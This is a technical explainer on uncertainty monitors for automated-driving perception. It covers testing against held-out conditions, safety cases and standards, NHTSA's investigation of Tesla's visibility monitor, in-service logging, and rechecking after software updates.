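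### Conditions that nobody listed

A readable monitor such as an uncertainty wrapper assigns every frame to a leaf of its decision tree, even when the frame contains a condition that the designers left out. Suppose the leaf for dry weather and daylight has an error rate of 2 per cent, and smoke from a burning field raises the rate to 30 per cent. If the tree has no measurement for smoke, the monitor still reports 2 per cent and gives "dry, daylight" as the reason. The explanation accurately describes what the tree measured, which makes the estimate look more trustworthy than it is.

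Vogt and colleagues argue that developers cannot consider every scenario when they define an operational design domain (ODD), because time of day, weather, landmarks, traffic and the appearance of objects can all change. Even a factor they do list can have no effect on the estimates in part of a tree. In the pedestrian tree by Gerber and colleagues, for example, visibility does not change the estimate for nearby pedestrians.

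The problem barely changes an average over many frames. If smoke affects one frame in 1,000, it raises the leaf's error rate from 2 to 2.03 per cent. Engineers are more likely to find the problem if they compare recordings within a leaf. At a 2 per cent error rate, most groups of 100 independent frames contain zero to five errors, so a drive with 30 errors in 100 frames suggests a missing factor, even if no one yet knows which one.

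They can also simulate the failure by leaving out a known factor. For example, they could build the tree without any measurement of haze and test it on hazy images. The difference between the stated and observed error rates would show how much one missing factor can distort the estimates, but not how much an unknown factor would distort them.

The best addition is a monitor that compares the whole image with the training data, because it can detect smoke even if nobody has listed smoke as a factor. If the monitor flags the frame, the system should withhold the leaf's 2 per cent estimate. The monitor can fail through feature collapse, and it cannot give an engineer a readable reason, which was the purpose of using the tree.

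### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

A method that perfectly identified unfamiliar images would still be poor at detecting errors, because an object detector can be right about unfamiliar images and wrong about familiar ones. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, the object detector with a threshold calibrated on clear days still found about two thirds of the objects at night and missed some by day.

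Suppose a detector misses 200 of the 1,000 daytime objects in a test set and 320 of the 1,000 night objects. A monitor recognises night perfectly and flags every night object.

| | Flagged (night) | Not flagged (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed objects | 320 | 200 |
| Found objects | 680 | 800 |

The monitor has an AUROC of 1 for detecting night but only 0.58 for detecting missed objects, because it flags 62 per cent of the missed objects and also 46 per cent of the found ones. A comparison that reports only the AUROC for night would greatly overstate how well the monitor works as a safety check.

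The same caution applies to the results for new cities and house numbers. De Vita and colleagues' 0.71 measures how well their score detects scenes from an unfamiliar city or kind of weather, not how well it detects wrong predictions. They also ran a simulator test closer to what a vehicle needs, in which their score was better than similar methods at recognising collisions one second ahead.

Detecting an unfamiliar input is still useful because it shows that the calibration evidence may not apply. The system should treat this warning separately from a high error estimate, which is a reason to distrust a particular output. If only the input is unusual, the output may well be right, but the calibration evidence no longer supports its stated probability. Slowing down slightly and recording the scene could be a reasonable response, but making an emergency stop for every unfamiliar shopfront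 would make the car unusable.

Engineers can use the unfamiliarity score as one input to an error estimate, alongside the network's confidence and the driving conditions, and then calibrate the estimate on labelled errors. The calibrated estimate works for the kinds of unfamiliar scenes in the calibration set, but nobody can check in advance that the same score corresponds to the same risk in other kinds of scene.

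### Adapting the network during a drive

Some researchers try to reduce the shift by letting the network adjust itself on the road, a technique called test-time adaptation. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for end-to-end driving models. Because the car has no labels, the method changes a few internal scaling values to reduce the entropy of the perception outputs. It also compares the position the model planned for the car with the position the car reached.

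On images with severe simulated corruption, the method recovered on average 36 per cent of the lost accuracy in the planned path and reversed 30 per cent of the increase in collisions. If corruption had raised the collision rate from 1 to 2 per cent, for example, reversing 30 per cent of that increase would lower the rate to 1.7 per cent. The method changed about 0.11 per cent of the model's parameters and took 20 milliseconds on average, a fifth of the time available at ten frames a second.

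The updates that produce these gains can also make the monitor's probabilities inaccurate. Engineers measured the error rates behind those probabilities on the original network, and each update changes the network slightly. At ten frames a second, there could be 36,000 updates in an hour, and a bound that holds for the original network is not guaranteed to hold after them.

Reducing entropy also changes the quantity that many monitors use as a warning. If the network's score for "pedestrian" rises from 0.6 to 0.95 without the network becoming more accurate, the entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.29 bits. With an alarm threshold of 0.5 bits, only the first output would trigger an alarm. Reducing entropy can also push scores below 0.5 further down. A faint pedestrian's score might fall from 0.4 to 0.2, which is below a typical detection threshold of 0.3.

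Fang and colleagues warn that reducing entropy alone can make a model confidently wrong and that small errors can accumulate over successive updates. Their method therefore rejects any update that does not improve the match between the planned and actual positions. It also keeps the parameters close to a moving average of earlier values, but that average can drift away from the original network. The position check can also miss perception errors, because a car that drives straight past an undetected pedestrian on the pavement may match its planned position perfectly.

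The tests do not show whether the method remains stable on long journeys. The researchers reset the parameters after each short scene on one dataset and after every sample on the other. The model also did not control the recorded car, so its mistakes could not change what happened next.

If a vehicle relies on calibrated estimates, the safest choice is to freeze its perception network during the drive and adapt it later with labelled data and a new calibration. Developers who need the network to adapt on the road should calibrate the complete adaptation procedure, including resets and rejected updates, on whole drives. They could also keep an unchanged copy of the network for the monitor. This would preserve the meaning of the old scores, but they would describe the copy's errors rather than the adapted network's.

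### Deliberately altered inputs

Someone can deliberately alter an object or image so that the perception network gives a wrong answer with low uncertainty. Hein and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers were almost completely confident on such images. Training with noise reduced this confidence but did not remove the problem.

Error rates measured in normal driving do not apply to deliberate attacks, because an attacker can search for a rare input that defeats the system. A monitor that uses the same camera and features as the perception network may fail along with it. The vehicle therefore needs at least one check that uses different information, such as whether lidar detects an obstacle in the planned path. An independent check makes an attack harder but does not guarantee safety, since an attacker could try to mislead both the perception network and the check.

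### A test that holds out whole conditions

Randomly chosen frames are a poor test of all these failures. If engineers split the frames of a night drive at random between training and test sets, the network is tested on a night it has already seen in training. Vogt and colleagues instead trained pixel-labelling networks only on daytime or clear-weather images and kept dawn, night, rain and snow for testing. De Vita and colleagues likewise kept some cities for testing, and in another experiment kept left turns, right turns and high speeds.

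A test plan for a perception monitor can follow these steps:

1. Sort the recordings by weather, light, place and kind of object before dividing them, and keep each drive in one piece.
2. Choose one group, such as night, and remove it from all the data used to train the network, build the monitor, calibrate it and set its thresholds.
3. Freeze the network and the monitor, then run both on the missing group without adjusting anything.
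4. Count the errors, the errors that triggered an alarm in time and the false alarms. Compare the stated error probabilities and interval coverage with the observed ones.
5. Repeat the test for every group and for dangerous combinations, such as rain at night.
6. Report the worst group as well as the average.

Pretraining can undermine the second step. If a foundation model or pretrained detector was trained on thousands of night images, removing night from the driving data does not make night unfamiliar to the model. Developers should record what the pretraining data contained. If they don't know, recordings from a new place or of a newly built object provide a more convincing test than a common condition such as night.

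To test a detector on an unknown object such as a cow, engineers have to remove every image that contains a cow from the training data. If they delete only the label "cow", the network learns to treat cows as background. They should also report cows that the detector ignored separately from cows that it misclassified, because an ignored cow has no box for the monitor to assess.

The table uses invented results to show how the measurements help to identify the fault.

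| Held-out group | Observed error | Stated error | Errors flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Probable fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random frames) | 3% | 3% | 80% | 5% | None visible |
| Night | 12% | 4% | 70% | 8% | Calibration lost, ranking mostly intact |
| New city | 4% | 4% | 75% | 40% | Alarm responds to unfamiliar scenery |
| Unknown animals | 60% | 3% | 5% | 5% | Collapsed features or a shared blind spot |

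At night, new calibration data might be enough, because the monitor still finds most of the errors. In the new city, the error probabilities are right, but the alarm threshold or the features need improving. Recalibration would not help with unknown animals, because the monitor flags errors no more often than correct outputs. It needs a different source of information to detect those errors.

The number of frames is a poor guide to how the monitor will handle a new condition. If it passes the test on ten held-out groups, the effective sample size is ten, even if the groups contain a million frames. If the groups were a random sample of conditions, ten passes would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the monitor fails in fewer than 26 per cent of conditions. The sample is not random, because engineers choose conditions they already know about. When the fleet later meets an unlisted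 condition, engineers should therefore test the existing monitor on recordings of it before using any of them for training.

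## Judging a monitor: safety case, rules and service record

An assessor deciding whether to accept a monitor needs a safety case that connects a claim about crashes to evidence about the perception network, the monitor and the vehicle's response. Once the vehicle is on the road, its service record shows whether the claim still holds. The US investigation of Tesla's system for detecting poor camera visibility shows what such a record can contain or lack.

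### The argument from claim to evidence

Suppose a developer claims that a car will hit a stopped vehicle at most once in 5 million kilometres within its operational design domain (ODD). This claim depends on the five supporting claims in the table.

| Supporting claim | Evidence that would do | Usual gap | Explanation that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer has listed the hazardous errors | Hazard analysis and simulated drives with inserted errors | The list holds only errors the developer thought of | Heat maps and groups of conditions that point to new causes |
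| The monitor catches a stated share of them in time | Alarm times over whole hazardous sequences, with an upper bound on missed alarms | An AUROC for single frames | Error counts that the assessor can repeat |
| The test data represent the ODD | Separate drives in each condition, compared with how often the fleet meets it | Many frames from few drives | Readable rules about operating conditions |
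| Monitor and network do not fail together | The share of the network's misses in which the monitor stayed silent, by condition | An assumption of independence | The conditions that joint failures have in common |
| The response is safe | Complete drives with real brakes and drivers, including false alarms | Tests that end at the alarm | A message that gives the kind and place of the error |

Strong evidence for one claim cannot make up for a gap in another. If the safety case allows one hazardous situation in 1,000 to end badly, a response that fails one time in 100 exceeds that limit tenfold, even if the monitor is perfect.

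**Timely detection** takes a lot of driving to demonstrate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor catches 99.9 per cent of hazardous cases, a developer needs about 3,000 independent hazardous cases without a missed alarm. Salay and colleagues' cautious estimate for the stopped-car scenario is about one hazardous case every 5,000 kilometres, so 3,000 cases would take about 15 million kilometres of driving.

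Developers therefore have to create most of the test cases themselves, and the assessor should ask how. Deleting a box from the detector's output tests the tracker and the planner, but not a monitor that reads the detector's inner layers, because those layers still encode the object. Adding glare or dust to the image tests the whole chain if the effect is realistic. The assessor should also ask for separate results on real misses, however few there are.

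**Representative data** matter because the overall share of perception errors that a monitor detects, like the coverage of a conformal interval, depends on the mix of driving conditions. The developer can correct for a known difference in this mix between the test drives and the road, but needs enough separate drives in each condition, such as low sun, to measure the share detected there. Tests that hold out whole conditions give some evidence about conditions the developer has not listed.

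**Joint failures** of network and monitor, like those of ensemble members, are easy to underestimate. Suppose the network misses a stopped car in one approach out of 1,000, and half of these misses are caused by sun on the lens, which also keeps the monitor from flagging them. At least one approach in 2,000 then contains an unflagged miss, even if the monitor failed to flag only 1 per cent of misses in an ordinary test. The assessor should look for a direct count of joint failures and distrust any calculation that multiplies the network's miss rate by the monitor's.

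Showing that the car responds safely requires tests that continue after the alarm, because a stop can itself cause a crash. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that two fatal US crashes involved Teslas standing still in live lanes with driver assistance switched on. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops, so outsiders cannot tell whether a monitor triggered either one.

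If the monitor responds with an alert, the driver has to be awake and attentive. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that a Tesla struck a parked patrol car in California in October 2026 and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Tesla's Full Self-Driving system on, but they had not independently confirmed this. Tesla's cars have a cabin camera for monitoring the driver, but according to the owner's manual this monitoring does not work in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. A safety case that relies on a driver also needs evidence that the driver will be awake and attentive.

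### Standards and laws

Three voluntary documents describe how to build such an argument. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a complete safety case but largely lets the developer choose the tests and pass marks. It also requires the developer to define indicators that would show, once the product is in service, whether a claim in the safety case is false. For a monitor, one indicator could be the number of late alarms per 10,000 kilometres.

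ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles, including training data, testing, the assurance argument and measures during operation. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can later replace with a full standard. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design and testing of complete automated driving systems, so a monitor is one of many safety measures within its scope.

Binding rules for driver assistance differ from those for vehicles that drive themselves. UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision, and requires manufacturers to monitor them in service and report to the approval authority. EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles, and requires a safety management system and reports on safety-relevant events. In 2025, a UN working party was also drafting a general regulation for automated driving systems, whose main elements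 included a safety case and monitoring in service. Developers and assessors should check which texts and amendments are in force in each country where the vehicle will drive.

A legal duty to explain the monitor's estimates is harder to find. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI to make its output interpretable to users, but it leaves type-approved road vehicles almost entirely to vehicle law. For these vehicles, it only requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when writing new rules. In practice, the stronger reason to provide explanations is that an assessor cannot check an argument without them.

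According to Digital Trends, China's mandatory national standard GB 44721-2026 applies from July 2027 to cars that drive themselves under set conditions, with or without a driver as the fallback. It requires safety assurance processes, sets performance requirements for responding to hazards, and calls for confirmatory tests by outside organisations.

The United States relies more on watching vehicles in use, investigating crashes and requiring recalls. This can reveal faults that testing missed, but sometimes only after a crash.

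### The investigation of Tesla's monitor

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that uses only cameras to perceive the road and requires constant driver supervision. When Tesla began to move away from radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system" meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. This detection system is therefore a perception monitor with a human as the fallback.

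In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles after four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the suspected defect as a failure of the system's engineering controls to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By March 2026, the agency had narrowed the suspected defect to the monitor's failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

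NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the evaluation, lists nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. The conditions of concern include glare and airborne obstructions such as dust.

Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings. In these, the system did not detect the degraded state, alerted the driver too late, or both. In each case, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. It is not entirely clear from NHTSA's wording whether this last finding also applies to the original nine crashes.

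An assessor would expect this pattern if the perception network and its monitor failed together. A poor view that hides the vehicle ahead from the network can also cause errors in a monitor that depends on the same cameras. NHTSA has not established this as the cause, and a badly chosen alarm threshold could produce the same pattern.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it under NHTSA's crash-reporting order seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed.

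That figure is weak support for the update. An "affected" crash might still have happened, and according to Tesla the update would probably have made no difference in the other six. Nine crashes are also a very small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random, the true share of such crashes that the update could affect might be anywhere from 7 to 70 per cent.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. This is the number of vehicles with FSD in the models under investigation, not the number that have had a failure. In the opening summary, which has the same title as the closing one, NHTSA extends its concerns to the updated monitor and adds six recent incidents that may be related. At that point the agency did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it.

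The crash count may be incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD in use, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), part of a separate audit of reporting delays, NHTSA notes that Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened.

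Tesla has not published how the monitor works. In its questions, NHTSA names two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and asks for training data and classification thresholds. This suggests that the monitor uses trained classifiers, but it is unclear whether they estimate the perception network's uncertainty or only recognise fog and glare. The case is therefore evidence about one monitor's alarms in service and can't be used to judge uncertainty estimation as a method.

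NHTSA also can't calculate a detection rate from the crashes. It selected them because something had gone wrong, so they leave out every drive on which the monitor warned the driver in time. To measure how well the monitor usually works, the agency needs to know how often the cars encountered poor visibility and what the monitor did each time.

### NHTSA's questions as a checklist

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The questions can serve as a checklist for almost any perception monitor. The table groups the most useful ones.

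| Subject | What NHTSA requests |
|---|---|
| Limits | Conditions in which the system stays on, conditions in which it hands over, and conditions it cannot recognise |
| Sensor range | Greatest distance for detecting and for classifying objects, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare |
| Timing | Intervals from obscured view to recognition, alert and disengagement |
| Monitor performance | Correct alarms, false alarms, correct silences and missed alarms, with the threshold and the reasons for changing it |
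| Data | Size of the training, validation and test sets, and the number of cases with fog, glare or dust |
| False braking | Changes made to reduce it, and their effect on missed detections |
| Alerts | Trigger, form, duration, and whether the driver can suppress them |
| Exposure | Monthly mileage in each driving mode |
| Updates | Date, reason, affected versions, and the expected and actual reduction in crashes |

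**Timing** needs the closest reading, because a single "response time" can hide a delay at any stage from detection to braking. If a car is travelling at 108 km/h (30 metres a second) when a dust cloud comes into view, the monitor might recognise the dust after 1.5 seconds and issue an alert 0.5 seconds later. If the driver then needs 5 seconds to take over, the car covers 210 metres before braking begins. Braking at 5 m/s² takes another 90 metres, so the car needs 300 metres in all, but an alert one second before impact would leave only 30 metres.

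A faster alert would save at most 15 metres in this example. Slowing down as soon as the monitor recognises the dust would save much more, because the car would lose speed during the 5 seconds the driver takes to respond. NHTSA therefore asks what the car does at or before disengagement, including any braking or steering.

**Conditions that the system cannot recognise** are the most revealing item on the list, because a developer can list them only after testing the monitor on conditions it was not built for. If the answer is empty, it is more likely that nobody ran such tests than that the monitor recognises everything. For each condition listed, the assessor should ask what protects the car instead, such as a lower speed, another sensor or a restriction of the ODD.

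That last option requires a stated ODD, because if a developer sets no limits on the operating conditions, an assessor cannot determine whether the test data represent them. NHTSA quotes public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether each is accurate.

Examples of the data are also worth requesting. NHTSA wants ten randomly selected examples of each condition that triggers the monitor. Without random selection, a developer could choose the ten clearest examples of a condition such as fog.

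Several of NHTSA's questions concern trade-offs Tesla made after release. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks why, and requests any tests of the effect on drivers. It also asks whether efforts to reduce needless braking in poor visibility changed the rate of missed detections. A system that interrupts drivers less can get better customer feedback even if it detects fewer hazards.

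NHTSA also asks about Tesla's public statement in April 2025 that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminated the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. The agency wants the test results and a list of the hardware and software versions that have the capability. It also requests everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only perception. An assessor elsewhere could ask any developer whether it ever compared its system with and without an independent sensor, and what the result was.

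For a monitor that outputs error probabilities, the checklist needs three additions:

- the stated and observed error rates in each operating condition
- the number of independent encounters behind each rate, as well as the number of frames
- the share of the network's hazardous misses during which the monitor stayed silent

### Where the case stands

Tesla's 24 answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. Those eight include the answers about crash details, past tests, design changes, driver alerts and false braking, so much of the evidence an assessor would want was due on the later date.

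Neither NHTSA nor Tesla appears to have announced a recall or the end of the investigation by early December 2026. Chakraborty (2026) explains in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* that the agency must complete an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall. The analysis does not establish that a defect exists.

The public may never see the most useful answers. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold marked information about eight reported incidents. The Dutch vehicle authority gave FSD provisional approval in April 2026, but Popa reports that the authority's file is sealed. An EU-wide vote on the system was expected in December 2026 at the earliest.

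### What operators disclose

Outsiders can learn little about a monitor from crash reports that omit the operating conditions. UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity in fatal Florida crash* (2026), which relays an Electrek article, describes a September 2026 crash that killed a passenger. Tesla confirmed that either FSD or Autopilot, its simpler driver-assistance system, was active. It withheld the software version, the description of the crash and whether the road met the system's operating conditions. Without these details, nobody outside the company and the agency can match the crash to a version of the monitor or to a claim in a safety case.

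Crash totals also need a fair comparison. In a letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and called the analysis behind Tesla's claim that FSD is far safer than human driving "weak and misleading". Even with accurate mileage, the comparison would be unfair if drivers switched FSD off in fog, because the FSD kilometres would then come mostly from easy conditions while the comparison group would include the hard ones.

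Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has described its safety-case method and publishes crash rates by distance driven. Outsiders can use this information to judge the complete service, but they cannot tell from a low crash rate how much the monitor contributes. The rate could also be low because the perception network rarely makes hazardous errors or because the routes are easy. To assess the monitor, a reader would need to know how many hazardous misperceptions occurred and how many of them triggered an alarm in time.

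### What to log in service

The operator can collect these figures if the vehicle records the right data. For each alarm, the log should contain:

- the sensor data for several seconds before and after it
- the perception output, the uncertainty estimate and the threshold
- the measured conditions and the explanation the monitor gave
- the times of the alarm, the alert and the response by the vehicle or driver
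- the versions of the network, the monitor, the tracker and the planner

A log that contains only alarms shows false alarms but not the errors the monitor missed. The vehicle should therefore also save recordings when the driver brakes hard, when the lidar and camera disagree, and at random times. Random recordings can capture errors that set off none of the other triggers.

Random recording produces a modest amount of data to label. Suppose 1,000 cars drive two hours a day at ten frames a second, and each saves one frame in 10,000. The fleet would collect 7,200 frames a day. If perception errs without an alarm in 0.5 per cent of frames, about 36 of the collected frames will show such an error. Short sequences would be better than single frames for errors that become dangerous only after several consecutive misses, though they cost more to label.

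Drivers' own reports of why they took over can be unreliable. Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026) describes a menu that asked drivers why they had taken over from FSD, with the choices parking, navigation, critical and other. The compulsory question annoyed many owners so much that they answered "critical" every time, and Tesla removed the menu in November 2026. A takeover is still a useful trigger for saving a recording, but trained annotators should decide the cause afterwards.

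Operators should test the safety case against precursors to crashes, which accumulate much sooner than crashes do. A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day takes 250 days to cover 5 million kilometres, the distance in which the earlier claim allows one crash. In the stopped-car scenario, the operator could log each time the tracker drops a stationary vehicle after nine misses, even when the detector finds it again before anything happens. If the safety case predicts two such events a month and the fleet records ten, the developer should investigate before the rarer run of 14 misses occurs in front of a stopped car.

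The safety case should state in advance what happens when an indicator exceeds its limit. The operator might restrict the ODD, lower the alarm threshold or withdraw the latest software. Without an agreed limit, it is too easy to explain away each event separately.

### Rechecks after an update

A software update that improves perception can still invalidate the evidence for the monitor. Suppose the old network makes 100 hazardous misses in 10,000 test approaches and the monitor flags 90 of them in time. The new network makes only 50, but the monitor flags just 35 because the remaining misses are harder to recognise. Misses without a timely alarm have therefore risen from 10 to 15, even though total misses have halved. A developer who tests only the network would see the improvement but not this increase.

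Updates of this size do occur. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the version Tesla began releasing in November 2026 has an upgraded vision encoder. Tesla claims this improved the rate of critical interventions 25-fold. A monitor that reads the encoder's features would need new reference data, because the new encoder produces different values for the same street.

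The release also changed how strictly the cabin camera monitors the driver's attention at some settings. If a system relies on the driver as its fallback, the evidence for the response would need rechecking at the same time.

| What changed | What may no longer hold | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Perception network | Error rates, feature distances and thresholds | Recalibrate, then count unflagged hazardous errors in each condition |
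| Camera or image processing | Measurements of blur, contrast and glare | Compare old and new measurements on the same scenes |
| Tracker or planner | How long a misperception must last to cause harm | Repeat the simulated drives with inserted errors |
| Alert or driver monitoring | The time a driver needs to respond | Test with drivers who do not expect the alert |
| Permitted roads or weather | The mix of conditions in the test data | Collect separate drives in the added conditions |

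Developers should run the old and the new software on the same labelled sequences and examine every hazardous case that only the old version caught. The total number of missed cases can stay the same even if the new version misses 20 that the old one caught and catches 20 that it missed. If engineers repeatedly choose the version that does best on the same 500 sequences, the software gradually fits those sequences, and the results overstate its performance. Some of the sequences should therefore be new for each release.

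Before the new monitor controls anything, it can run silently in the fleet while the old one still triggers responses. The developer can then compare the two on real roads and see how many more false alarms the new one would have raised. Closed-track or simulated tests are still needed to show how the car or driver would respond to the new alarms, since these trigger nothing during silent running.

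The operator must also know which version each car runs. NHTSA did not know which cars had Tesla's update when it opened the engineering analysis, and without that information no one can attribute a fall in crashes to the update. The old monitor's safety case and service record must stay open until every car has switched to the new one.
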